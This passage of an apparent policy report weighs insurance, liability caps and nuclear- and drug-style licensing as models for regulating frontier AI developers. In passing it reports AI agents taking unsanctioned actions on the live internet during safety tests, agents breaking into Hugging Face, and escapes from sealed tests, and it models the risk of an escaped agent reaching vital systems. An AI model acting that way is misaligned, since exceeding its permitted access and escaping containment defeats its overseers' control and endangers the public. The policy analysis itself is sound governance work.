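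Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits by disappointed investors, so some pessimism is normal. But the warning fits what insurers are offering. Investors bought shares despite it, and Anthropic raised $81 billion in November, the largest initial share offering on record, as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Shareholders evidently don't insist on catastrophe cover, so only a legal requirement is likely to make developers buy it on a large scale.

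### Too little capital for the largest loss

The table compares the sums available with the $1 trillion loss used earlier as an example.

| Sum | What it is | Share of a $1 trillion loss |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | Largest limits on policies written for AI | 0.005% |
| $300 million | OpenAI's reported cover for emerging AI risks | 0.03% |
| $500 million | Roughly the most Trout expects insurers to sell one developer | 0.05% |
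| $1.5 billion | Anthropic's copyright settlement | 0.15% |
| $2 billion | Trout's proposed minimum cover | 0.2% |
| $20 billion | Trout's ceiling for what private insurers could cover for one company | 2% |
| $81 billion | Proceeds of Anthropic's share offering | 8.1% |
| $100 billion | Yearly limit of the US terrorism insurance backstop | 10% |
| $1.1 trillion | Spare capital of all US property and casualty insurers | 110% |

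The state laws treat an incident as catastrophic if it causes more than $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI's reported insurance would pay less than a third of a $1 billion loss, and the largest policy written specifically for AI would pay a twentieth.

The $500 million is the coverage Trout thinks insurers would be willing to sell, while the $20 billion is what they could afford, so willingness is the tighter limit. The $1.1 trillion at the bottom is not really available, because it also backs policies on homes, cars and factories. An insurer that staked all its spare capital on one AI developer could be unable to pay claims from the next hurricane.

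When a risk is too big for one insurer, several normally share it. Forty insurers could share a $2 billion policy by taking $50 million each. Each could then pass part of its share to a reinsurer, a company that insures insurers. This already works for large properties and ships, but each insurer must believe it understands the risk or trust another insurer that does.

Catastrophe bonds, which Reti and Weil propose for AI, bring in money from outside the insurance industry. Investors might put $200 million into a trust for three years and receive interest well above the usual rate. The trust pays the insurer if the disaster happens and otherwise returns the money to the investors. Hurricane bonds can use wind speed or total insured losses as the trigger. An AI bond would need a trigger that outsiders could verify as easily, but experts might disagree for years about whether a model caused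 a power failure. Investors also like hurricane bonds because a storm rarely moves the stock market. An AI catastrophe probably would, so investors could lose money on the bond and their shares at the same time.

### Too few losses to set a price

Insurers usually start from past claims when they set premiums. Suppose five frontier developers have each operated for five years without a catastrophe, or 25 company-years in total. If each developer's true chance of catastrophe were 0.1% a year, that clean record would be almost certain. But if the chance were 11% a year, it would still occur about one time in 20. The accurate premium for $2 billion of cover is $2 million a year in the first case and $220 million in the second, and an insurer can't tell from the record which is closer.

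This range may help explain why the insurers Trout spoke to suggested premiums of 6–10% of the sum insured, because an insurer that can't rule out a high risk will charge for one. More years of experience would narrow the range only slowly, and the models of 2031 may have little in common with those of 2026.

The size of a loss is just as hard to predict. CSIS compares an error by Air Canada's chatbot, which cost the airline 812 Canadian dollars, with Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. In October 2025 the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, tested generative AI against nine standard criteria for whether private insurers can cover a risk. CSIS reports that generative AI failed three outright. Two were the maximum possible loss and the insurer's lack of information about the customer. CSIS gives the third as the average loss in one passage and the frequency of losses in another,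 but in either case the problem is a shortage of past claims.

Where records are short, insurers can model the causes of a loss. A hurricane model combines the chance of a storm, its likely path and the strength of the buildings in the way. An AI insurer could do something similar for an escaped agent:

chance of a serious escape × chance of reaching vital systems × chance that nobody stops it in time

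If the first has a 10% chance of happening each year, the second a 5% chance and the third a 20% chance, the yearly risk of all three happening is 0.1%. But each estimate could be three times too low, in which case the true risk would be 27 times higher, or 2.7%.

The model is still useful because an insurer can study each part separately, without waiting for a disaster. The UK AI Security Institute found that OpenAI and Anthropic models took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety-test runs, or 8%. This is evidence about the first factor, but most such actions would fall well short of a serious escape, and a test run is very different from a year of operation. Telemetry on failed containment would be better evidence because it would come from the developer's real systems.

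The broker Gallagher Re concluded in June that underwriters couldn't properly evaluate frontier models, partly because developers had restricted access to the strongest ones, such as Mythos. It said this left insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk". Poor information also leads to adverse selection, in which the riskiest customers are the most eager to buy coverage. Mandatory insurance would reduce this problem by making careful developers buy coverage too.

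Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger from AI depends largely on how developers build it and how societies govern it. If he is right, an industry-wide average premium would overcharge careful developers and undercharge reckless ones, so an insurer would have to examine each company's choices. Ortutay reports that Amodei also wants "rigorous, mandatory testing" by government agencies or outside organisations that they license. An insurer could use the results if the law let it see them.

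The price of insurance also depends on how much the courts would make a developer pay. Americans bring most injury claims under state law, so a federal act that broadly preempted state law could reduce what developers owe and what their insurers have to pay. Amodei opposes broad preemption, according to Zvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Until Congress decides, insurers have to guess how the law will treat these claims as well as how risky the technology is.

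### One fault, thousands of claims

Ordinary insurance relies on customers having their accidents at different times. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. It expects ten losses a year, or $10 million in claims. If the losses are independent, more than 20 will occur in fewer than one year in 500, so $20 million is enough to cover the claims in almost any year.

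Now suppose all 1,000 customers use the same AI model, and there is a 1% chance that a fault in it harms every one of them. The insurer still pays $10 million a year on average. But in a year when the fault occurs it owes $1 billion, so it needs to have 50 times as much money available.

Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the Financial Times that insurers can't afford an AI provider's mistake that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". CSIS gives the example of the faulty CrowdStrike software update in 2024, which stopped computers at many companies on the same day. The claims against a frontier developer could all fall under one policy, whose limit would cap what its insurer paid. But the same insurer might also cover many of the developer's customers, and would have to pay them separately.

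Reinsurers reduce this danger by collecting unrelated risks from around the world, such as hurricanes in Florida and earthquakes in Japan. A fault in a popular AI model could cause losses in both places at the same time, so covering AI in more countries helps less. A reinsurer with a large and varied business can still tolerate a small share of the AI risk, because it can balance that share against hurricanes and earthquakes. A mutual owned by five developers would have no such variety and would need reinsurance even more.

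### How a government backstop can subsidise risk

Governments have stepped in before when insurers withdrew from a risk of this kind. After IRA bombs in London in 1992 and 1993, Britain created Pool Re to keep terrorism insurance available for commercial property. The United States passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002, after the September 11 attacks.

Under the American scheme, once the US Treasury has certified an act of terrorism, an insurer pays a deductible based on its premium income and the government pays 80% of its losses above that. An insurer with a $1 billion deductible and $11 billion of covered losses would pay $3 billion, and the government would pay $8 billion. The government charges nothing in advance, but it can later recover some of the money through a surcharge on policies. Pool Re charges its members for their cover and pays claims from its own fund before turning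 to the British Treasury.

A free government guarantee subsidises whoever creates the risk. Suppose a developer has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $60 billion loss, and has just enough money to pay for it. Its expected cost is $60 million a year, so halving the risk would save it $30 million a year. If a private insurer covers the first $20 billion for a premium equal to the expected loss, and the government covers the rest for free, the developer pays $20 million a year and taxpayers bear an expected $40 million. Halving the risk now saves the developer only $10 million a year, so a safety programme that does this for $25 million a year would no longer save it money.

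A July 2026 report by 37 authors, including people from AIUC, Aon, Anthropic and OpenAI, warned that the terrorism act works as a subsidy in practice and cited evidence that it had created moral hazard. The warning is notable because the group includes likely beneficiaries of a similar scheme for AI.

As with the backstop Weil suggests, the government could restore the incentive only by pricing the risk itself. Defenders of a backstop can reply that the alternative may be an unplanned rescue. Trout calls the carelessness that comes from expecting a bailout "charity hazard". If a developer already expects the government to rescue it, an explicit scheme with a rough charge could be better than an implicit one with no charge.

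### CSIS's four proposals

In September 2026, CSIS proposed four ways to bring insurers back into the market.

1. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would run a database of AI incidents. Companies could report most events anonymously, with some protection from enforcement, as American pilots do with near misses. Reporting would be compulsory for severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure.
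2. State insurance regulators would work with federal officials on how broad AI exclusions should be, map what businesses can't insure, and set a deadline for insurers to state whether each type of policy covers AI. Lloyd's of London imposed a similar duty for cyber risk from 2019.
3. Congress would prepare a federal backstop in layers, modelled on the nuclear industry's. The July report suggests about $500 million of private cover, then an industry fund in the low tens of billions. The government would pay only above that.
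4. Governments would license independent bodies to verify AI systems, and speed up work on the standards they use.

The database is the cheapest of these and would help with pricing, though mainly for small, common losses. Some reports could help attackers. A report on how an agent got out of a sealed test, for example, could show others how to do the same. CSIS argues that reports of AI failures give attackers little help, which is true of a report about a chatbot that invents a medical code. There are also so few frontier developers that readers might easily guess who filed an anonymous report. A regulator could give insurers the detailed version in confidence.

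The second proposal would replace silent cover with an explicit statement of whether a policy covers AI losses. This would be useful even if the policy excluded them, because a licensing authority has to know which policies would pay before it can accept one as proof of financial responsibility.

The third would add far more money than the present market offers. If the industry fund held $20 billion and five developers contributed equally, each would owe $4 billion after an accident. Anthropic could pay that from its share offering, but a start-up probably couldn't. The first two layers would still cover only about 2% of a $1 trillion loss, so Congress would have to decide whether taxpayers or victims bore the rest. CSIS wants the law to define in advance what counts as an AI catastrophe. It cites Merck's dispute with its insurers, which took more than six years to settle, over whether they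 could treat a 2017 cyberattack as an act of war.

The fourth has gone furthest in law. Connecticut will license up to five verification bodies in a voluntary pilot from July 2027, and courts will be able to give weight to their findings. CSIS answers Weil's worry about paid verifiers by arguing that these bodies would need a public licence and that an insurer relying on one would still have its own money at stake. This answers the worry only where an insurer is involved. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the idea of these bodies, funded the CSIS paper, which is a reason to look for independent support.

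The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May that worries about insuring AI would prove "exaggerated or unwarranted". Existing policies already cover some AI claims, and they expect a separate market to grow as it did for cyber risk. They may well be right about ordinary business losses, but the cyber market took about 20 years to mature, and many cyber policies still exclude the worst catastrophes. CSIS says its backstop would cost nothing if the optimists are right, because it would never pay out. Even an unused guarantee can do harm, however, if developers take bigger risks because it exists.

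### If nobody sells the required cover

If a legislature requires $2 billion of insurance and no insurer will sell it, the requirement becomes a ban unless the law provides for that case. Such a ban can be effective. Nearly all major oil ports require tankers to carry liability insurance, so when the United States and its European allies cut off that insurance for ships carrying Iranian crude in 2012, Iran's exports fell sharply.

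Some supporters of strict regulation might welcome a ban of this kind because they think the public shouldn't have to take a risk that no insurer will take. A refusal is good evidence of danger if the insurer has examined the developer and found it careless. But at present, insurers would refuse both careful and careless developers because they can't tell them apart. An insurer also doesn't have to give a developer the written reasons, hearing or appeal that a regulator normally would.

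The legislature could lower the required cover to the amount the market sells. At the 6–10% rates that Trout reports, $500 million of cover would cost $30–50 million a year, which a large developer could easily afford. The legislature could also let developers prove that they have the money themselves. Anthropic could set aside $2 billion, or 2.5% of the proceeds of its offering. Victims would then have a fund to claim from, but no outside insurer would have examined the company. A captive insurer, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered, has the same drawback.

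Or the state could take on the loss, as Congress did in 1976 when insurers would not cover the makers of a swine flu vaccine. A government that does this should get at least the rights a private insurer would demand, including access to the developer's records and the power to refuse cover. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, would instead leave the largest risks uninsured, require cover for certain uses of AI, and use higher punitive damages to deter uninsurable catastrophes.

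A licence could require a developer to have both insurance and reserves, for example $500 million of cover from an independent insurer and another $1.5 billion in a protected fund. The regulator could lower the insurance requirement, and raise the reserve by the same amount, after publishing a finding that no insurer offered that much cover to any developer. It should not do so just because insurers had refused one applicant while covering its competitors, since that refusal might be the regulator's best warning about the applicant.

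## Nuclear power: licence, data link and insurance pool

The owner of an American nuclear power plant needs a licence to run it. To keep the licence, the owner must buy insurance and be able to send reactor data to the government in an emergency. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, issues and enforces the licences. Congress and the regulators built this system in stages from the 1950s, so there is a long record of what it has caught and missed.

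### From construction permit to operating licence

Under the traditional licensing route, a company needs a construction permit before building a plant and an operating licence before running it. The permit application contains a preliminary safety analysis of the site and design, and the licence application contains the final version. Under *Appendix E to Part 50* of the Code of Federal Regulations, the company must also explain at each step how it would cope with an emergency. NRC engineers check the analysis, an outside committee of experts gives a second opinion, and people who live nearby can ask for a hearing.

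A company that has a permit but no licence can lose a lot of money. The owner of the Shoreham plant on Long Island spent about $6 billion building it, but the county refused to take part in an evacuation plan. The plant closed in 1989 without entering commercial service. That year the NRC introduced a combined licence, which settles most questions before construction starts. The NRC then only has to find that the finished plant meets the criteria in its licence.

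In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) suggest the NRC's two permissions as one model for approving AI. They particularly like the requirement to build in accident prevention, which for AI could mean isolating a model from outside networks and making its weights hard to steal. A developer that needed one licence for training and another for release could end up like Shoreham's owner, unable to use what it had built. A training licence should therefore state which tests the finished model will have to pass.

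An operating licence lasts up to 40 years, and the NRC can renew it for 20 years at a time. It comes with technical specifications, which limit things like coolant leaks and how long the plant may run with a safety pump out of order. If the operator can't fix a problem in time, it has to shut the reactor down. The NRC doesn't need to issue an order or prove that anyone is in danger, because the operator accepted the limits when it took the licence. A duty in an AI licence to pause a test when an agent escapes would work the same way.

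### Inspectors, notices and penalties

The NRC usually keeps two resident inspectors at each plant, and specialists visit during the year to check areas such as radiation protection and security. *Trump has undermined the agency* (Nilsen, 2026) quotes an NRC employee who said that inspectors had found problems, some significant, that the plants had missed. Resident inspectors work for the government, so a company can't choose them or decide what they may look at, the way OpenAI did with the researchers who examined the Hugging Face breach.

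Operators must also report certain events by telephone. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* sets three main deadlines for these calls.

| Deadline | Examples |
|---|---|
| One hour | Any declared emergency |
| Four hours | Start of a shutdown that the technical specifications require; unplanned emergency shutdown of a running reactor; an event for which the company plans a safety-related news release |
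| Eight hours | Serious damage to one of the plant's main safety barriers; taking a radioactively contaminated person to hospital |

California gives AI developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, which is 45 times the longest of these deadlines. Like LawAI's suggested rule for AI, the nuclear rules mostly require reports of things the operator can observe, whether or not anyone is hurt. Such broad triggers produce many minor reports, and the NRC says the vast majority of reports don't require it to activate its emergency response.

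The NRC can fine an operator about $370,000 a day for each violation. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells its power at $40 per megawatt-hour takes in $960,000 a day, so closing it costs the owner more than twice the maximum daily fine for a single violation. During a shutdown, the NRC also focuses on everything else the owner must fix before restarting.

The NRC can order a plant to shut down immediately and hold the hearing afterwards. In March 1987 it closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because operators had been sleeping on duty. Its two reactors stayed shut for roughly two years or more. A threat to shut down a nuclear plant is more believable than a threat to suspend a popular AI model, because other power stations can usually replace one plant's electricity.

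### The emergency data link

Reactor data normally stay at the plant. In an emergency, the operator must switch on the Emergency Response Data System, which sends readings directly from the plant's computers to the NRC's operations centre and regional offices. According to the NRC, the plant's home state also receives the readings, and another state within ten miles can receive them too.

NRC's *Emergency Response Data System (Generic Letter 89-15)* (1989) describes a voluntary system for sending a limited set of readings. The NRC made it compulsory in 1991. The readings cover reactor power, coolant pressure and temperature, emergency cooling water flow, radiation levels, conditions inside the containment building and the weather. The plant sends a new set at least once a minute and normally has to test the link every quarter.

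The operator must turn the system on as soon as possible after declaring an alert or a more serious emergency, and within an hour. The least serious class of emergency, an "unusual event", doesn't require it. The NRC's main job in an emergency is to monitor the operator and make sure it recommends the right measures for people outside the plant, such as evacuation. The NRC does not use the data to run the reactor.

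The data flow only after the operator recognises an emergency, which is a serious weakness for anyone copying the system. OpenAI's staff let the tests continue after two warnings, so a link on the NRC's terms would have stayed off until after the agents had broken into Hugging Face. An AI regulator would do better with a link that switches on automatically.

### Insurance and the retrospective premium

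When Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, insurers together offered only $60 million of cover for a reactor accident, and companies were reluctant to build plants without a limit on what they might owe. The government promised another $500 million and capped liability at the total. Starting in 1975, Congress gradually replaced the government's share with payments from the industry.

Today an operator can't keep its licence without this cover. Each site needs a $500 million policy from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of ordinary insurance companies. If an accident causes more damage than that, owners owe a retrospective premium for every large reactor in the country. The charge is the same for each reactor, whoever caused the accident (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

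NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the maximum at about $158 million per reactor. There are 95 reactors in the scheme, including one in California that closed decades ago. If a court decides that claims may exceed both layers, each owner can owe up to 5% more, or $7.9 million per reactor. The most that victims could receive from the industry is therefore

$500 million + 95 × ($158 million + $7.9 million) = $16.26 billion

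An owner of 20 reactors could owe $3.3 billion for an accident at another company's plant. It could pay over several years, because the law limits the main charge to just under $25 million per reactor per year. The second layer would bring in about $2.3 billion a year and take more than six years to collect in full. Once payouts pass 15% of the funds, further payouts require a federal court to approve a plan for whom to pay first.

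The law caps liability at this total. If damages exceed it, Congress has committed to deciding whether victims need more help, but it hasn't promised any amount. The operator of Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant has paid more than ¥10 trillion (over $60 billion) in compensation since the 2011 meltdowns, nearly four times what the American scheme could provide.

The first layer is cheap. In 2025 the average site paid about $1.5 million for its $500 million of cover, or 0.3%. The insurers Trout spoke to suggested 6–10% for frontier AI, 20 to 33 times the nuclear rate. Insurers have had nearly 70 years to study reactors, and they know that the pool's other members will pay for the worst losses.

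The law simplifies claims in two ways. The insurance covers anybody who is legally responsible for the accident, including the company that supplied a faulty valve, so victims don't have to work out whom to sue. After a sufficiently serious release of radiation, operators have to give up most of their legal defences, and victims don't need to prove negligence. Trout thinks that strict liability and putting liability on a single party both help insurers make an industry safer.

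The scheme has faced one large test, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, when equipment failures and operators' mistakes led to a partial meltdown. Within days, insurers were paying living expenses to families who had left the area, and they later compensated more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. By 2003, when the last lawsuit ended, the insurers had paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. The first layer had $140 million available at the time of the accident, so no other reactor owner had to contribute. Very little radiation escaped, however, so the accident did not test the scheme severely.

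Cleaning up the damaged reactor cost far more, about $1 billion. The NRC worried that an owner might be unable to pay such a bill, so it now requires at least $1.06 billion of separate insurance for damage at each reactor site. An AI licence could similarly require insurance that would pay for tracing and shutting down escaped agents even if their developer was going bankrupt.

A company's promise to pay later is useful only if the company has the money when payment is due. *Nuclear Regulation*, a 2004 report by Congress's auditing agency, the GAO, examined this problem for plants owned by limited liability companies, whose parent companies might not have to cover their debts. An AI developer could likewise put its riskiest model in a subsidiary with few assets, so the licence should require the parent company to guarantee the payment.

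### Peer review and the mutual insurer

The industry set up its own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), within months of the Three Mile Island accident. About every two years, an INPO team that includes staff from other companies' plants spends around two weeks at each site and gives it a grade from 1 to 5. INPO doesn't publish the grades, but it reveals them to the industry's chief executives at their meetings.

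The plants' owners also own Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual that is now the only provider of the compulsory insurance for damage on site. It requires members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. A badly run plant therefore costs its owner more to insure, and the owner's chief executive has to face peers who know why and who would share the losses and public anger after an accident.

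The mutual that Trout, Kvist and Dattani propose for AI would have a harder job than Nuclear Electric Insurance because it would cover harm to outsiders. Nuclear Electric Insurance mainly covers damage to its members' own plants and the income they lose while a plant is closed.

Peach Bottom is the best-documented evidence that peer review can change a company. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. After the NRC closed the plant, INPO told the owner's board that senior management was the problem, and the company's top two executives soon left. The political scientist Joseph Rees tells this story in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) and argues that INPO's influence depends partly on having the NRC's power behind it.

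The industry's performance also improved. American reactors produced less than 60% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and have produced around 90% since the early 2000s. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer. But the NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, operators gained experience, and the deregulation of electricity markets in the 1990s gave many owners a stronger reason to keep their reactors running. Because INPO's grades are confidential, outsiders can't easily check whether plants with higher premiums improved faster. There is reasonably good evidence that peer review helped, but little evidence that the price of insurance did.

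### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole about the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Acidic cooling water had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick had been holding back water at roughly 150 times atmospheric pressure.

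The leak had lasted for years and left many signs. From 1999, rust particles clogged the filters of the plant's radiation monitors so quickly that workers changed them every day or two. In 2000, staff photographed rust-coloured deposits on the lid but restarted the reactor without cleaning the whole lid. Resident inspectors knew about the filters and some other symptoms but didn't connect them. The NRC considered the plant a good performer, so it had no special reason to look harder. INPO's reviews didn't prevent the damage either.

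In August 2001, after cracked nozzles had turned up at another plant, the NRC asked operators of similar reactors to inspect their own nozzles by the end of the year or justify waiting. FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until it refuelled the reactor in the spring. It told the NRC that earlier inspections had found no leaking nozzles, but it didn't make clear that deposits had hidden part of the lid. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant, then accepted a compromise date of February 16, 2002. The agency's inspector general later found that concern about the cost to FirstEnergy had influenced the decision.

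Inspection and reporting failed together because each relied on the other. The inspectors relied on the company for information about a part of the reactor that people can examine only during a shutdown, and that information was wrong. The duty to report serious damage within eight hours didn't help because nobody had discovered the damage. The data link stayed off because nobody had declared an emergency.

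The NRC fined FirstEnergy $5.45 million, the agency's largest fine ever. In 2006 the company agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution, and juries convicted two former employees of misleading the NRC. The two-year shutdown cost the company the most, around $600 million in repairs and replacement power, which was more than 100 times the fine.

An AI regulator could make the same mistake with a reputable developer that says its earlier tests found nothing. The regulator should ask what those tests could have detected. If the answer is unclear, it needs to be able to stop the activity and inspect for itself, even if stopping is expensive.

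### Slow reviews and the reforms of 2025 and 2026

Critics say the NRC has made reactors slow and expensive to build. The agency took nearly four years to license two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, according to Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026), an opinion piece that favours the current reforms. After Three Mile Island, the NRC also changed its requirements while many plants were under construction, so builders had to redo work.

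Defenders reply that licensing causes only part of the delay. Vogtle's reactors started commercial operation more than 11 years after the NRC licensed them. They cost over $30 billion, more than twice the original estimate, after the builders began with an incomplete design and their main contractor went bankrupt. Faster licensing would not have solved those problems. But the critics are right that late or changing regulatory demands can cost a lot without adding much safety.

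In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, directing the NRC to rewrite its rules. POWER Magazine's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026) reports that the order requires decisions on new reactors within 18 months and on renewals within 12. The NRC charges applicants fees, and the order enforces the deadlines by capping these fees.

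The agency has since changed or proposed to change most parts of the licensing process:

- In July 2026 it proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing, described in Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. The NRC would concentrate on the most important safety systems during construction and let some early site work begin once it had accepted an application for review.
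- A final rule in October lets applicants reuse safety evidence from demonstration reactors that the Energy or War Department has authorised. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule* notes that opponents fear this will weaken independent civilian oversight, partly because some of the data may be classified. The NRC says it will still make its own review.
- Another final rule sets deadlines for contested hearings and applies to proceedings announced from December 3, as National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) explains.
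- In November the NRC also moved to limit its outside safety committee to reviews that the law requires, and to "novel or noteworthy" questions, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026).

NRC reviews show early signs of getting faster. The agency recently approved construction of a small reactor in 14 months, four months ahead of schedule. One approval is weak evidence, though, and nobody yet knows whether reviewers miss more faults when they work faster.

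The NRC is also inspecting existing plants less, and in March it estimated that its changes would cut routine inspection hours by 38%. It is keeping two resident inspectors at each plant, but it has dropped five of their inspection procedures and moved the most important parts into others, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The NRC argues that some inspections took many hours and found very little, and that operators' good performance justifies a lighter burden. Cutting inspections for these reasons is a sensible way to use scarce inspectors, but Davis-Besse also had a good record before workers found the hole.

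*Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) describes a September proposal that would revise the rules on reporting events short of an emergency and reduce routine paperwork. If inspectors spend fewer hours at a plant, the NRC will depend more on what operators report, so cutting inspections and reporting together is riskier than cutting either alone.

Meanwhile the agency's staff fell from 2,957 in July 2024 to 2,477 in June 2026, according to GAO figures relayed by Freedom Bunker. Nine in ten of those who left retired or resigned. Most of the officials and outside groups the GAO interviewed were not worried about safety or delays. But Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators in May that the most experienced staff were leaving and that the trend was "unsustainable", according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*.

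Hiring early has its own risks. In 2007 the NRC expected at least 20 applications for 29 reactors and expanded to about 4,000 staff by 2010, but most of those reactors were never built. An AI regulator that hired to match today's forecasts of new models could make the same mistake, though software specialists would probably be easier to reassign than reactor engineers.

### Whether the liability cap is a subsidy

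The other main criticism is that Price-Anderson makes the public carry part of the industry's risk. Suppose an accident would cause $116 billion of damage. The industry would pay about $16 billion, and victims or taxpayers would bear the other $100 billion. If a reactor has a 1 in 100,000 chance of such an accident each year, the cap is worth

$100 billion ÷ 100,000 = $1 million per reactor per year

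At a probability of 1 in 10,000, the subsidy would be worth $10 million, and at 1 in a million, $100,000. Nobody can measure such small probabilities precisely, so published estimates differ widely. In 1990 the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put the subsidy at about $22 million per reactor per year. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected that calculation in 1998 and got $2.3 million. The Congressional Budget Office estimated $600,000 in 2008, less than 1% of the cost of nuclear electricity.

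Supporters of the cap say that removing it would not help victims much. An operator that owed $116 billion would go bankrupt, and without the pool its victims might receive less than $16 billion. Victims of a serious accident also get paid now without having to prove fault. Congress could keep the pool, which does benefit victims, and still make the operator that caused the accident liable for damages above what the pool pays. The operator would then have more of its own money at stake, even if it could never pay the whole sum.

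Caps can also outlast the reason for them. Congress passed Price-Anderson as a ten-year measure to help a new industry get started, but has extended it repeatedly, most recently to the end of 2065. If Congress gives AI developers a similar cap, it should set an expiry date and renew the cap only on evidence that insurers still can't cover the risk.

### What carries over to AI

For an AI regulator, the most useful parts of the nuclear system are those that don't require understanding exactly how a model works. A licence can set limits that trigger an automatic stop, require quick reports of observable events, and give resident inspectors access that the company can't withdraw.

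Congress could also copy retrospective premiums, but they would raise much less money. If five developers each paid what is owed for one reactor, they would contribute $830 million, compared with nearly $16 billion from the owners of the 95 reactors. Developers might also owe the premiums just as they lost much of their income, because a government might suspend all similar models after an AI catastrophe. Within 14 months of the Fukushima accident, Japan had shut down all its remaining reactors.

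Peer review would face more resistance from AI developers than it did from nuclear utilities. Most American utilities were local monopolies when they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, so they could share safety lessons without losing customers. AI developers compete for the same customers and staff. A peer-review body could still share information about failed containment or stolen credentials, which reveals less about how a company builds its models.

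Reactors stay in one place, and only 94 are in operation. A large AI data centre also stays in one place, but closing it would not stop stolen copies of a model from running elsewhere.

Engineers can also calculate how much heat a reactor produces and how much water it needs, so they know which readings to send to the NRC and which values are dangerous. Nobody has an equivalent list of readings and dangerous values for an AI model. Under a new NRC proposal for very small reactors, a reactor would qualify for a simpler licence only if it held no more than ten tonnes of nuclear fuel and an accident would expose people at the site boundary to no more than a set dose of radiation, according to National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*. A compute threshold for AI resembles the fuel limit, but nobody can yet calculate an AI equivalent of the radiation dose.

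AI probably differs from nuclear power most in its pace of change. The average American reactor is about 42 years old, and its owner needs the NRC's approval for major changes to the design. A frontier developer may release several models in 14 months, the time the NRC needed for its recent fast review. If an AI regulator examined each model as thoroughly as the NRC examines a reactor, the developer would often replace the model before the review was finished. The regulator would do better to license the company, check its security and containment continuously, and save the longest reviews for models that can do something clearly more dangerous than their predecessors.

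## Medicines: approval before sale, monitoring afterwards

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved 46 drugs in 2025 that had never before been sold in the country, according to its report *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026). The projection on Mondaq implies at least 57 new frontier models a year. An AI regulator's workload could therefore be closer to the FDA's than to that of the NRC, which only occasionally licenses a new reactor.

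### How the burden of proof moved to companies

Until 1938, an American company could sell almost any medicine without permission. The Food and Drugs Act of 1906 dealt mainly with labels, so the government could act against a false claim only after the product was on sale. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of Clark Stanley, who sold a "snake oil" liniment. In 1916 government chemists found that it contained mostly mineral oil, and Stanley was fined $20. The American state laws on frontier AI similarly require disclosure and punish false statements.

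In 1937 the S.E. Massengill company began selling a liquid form of a common drug for strep throat. The company had checked its flavour, appearance and smell, but not whether it was poisonous. Its solvent was a toxic chemical found in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died before FDA inspectors had recovered the remaining stock. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024), a proposal for approving frontier AI, describes how the disaster led Congress to require evidence of safety before sale.

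The 1938 law still favoured companies, because a drug could go on sale if the FDA did not object within 60 days. When a company applied in 1960 to sell the sedative thalidomide, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey had to keep rejecting the application as incomplete to prevent its automatic approval. Doctors abroad then found that thalidomide caused severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress changed the law so that a new drug now stays off the market until the FDA approves it. Congress also made companies prove that their drugs work.

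The FDA must refuse to approve a drug if the company's tests "do not show that such drug is safe", so a drug with inconclusive results can't be sold. Under the FRONTIER Act, inconclusive results would not be enough to stop a release, because the Secretary of Commerce would need evidence of imminent danger.

### Three phases and an application

A company first tests a drug in the laboratory and on animals. It then sends the FDA the results and a plan for human trials, which may start after 30 days unless the FDA objects. An ethics board must also approve each trial, and the FDA can halt one at any time.

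| Stage | Typical number of people | What the company wants to find out | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 20–100 | Which doses are safe | About 70% |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred | Whether the drug seems to work, and its side effects | About 33% |
| Phase 3 | 300–3,000 | Whether the benefits outweigh the risks | 25–30% |

These rough figures, from the FDA's public guide to drug development, together imply that about 6% of the drugs that enter phase 1 get through all three phases.

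The company then applies to sell the drug for a particular use. FDA doctors and statisticians check the data, and inspectors may visit the factory and the trial sites. For a novel drug, the FDA takes 60 days to check that the application is complete, then aims to decide within ten months, or six if the drug has priority.

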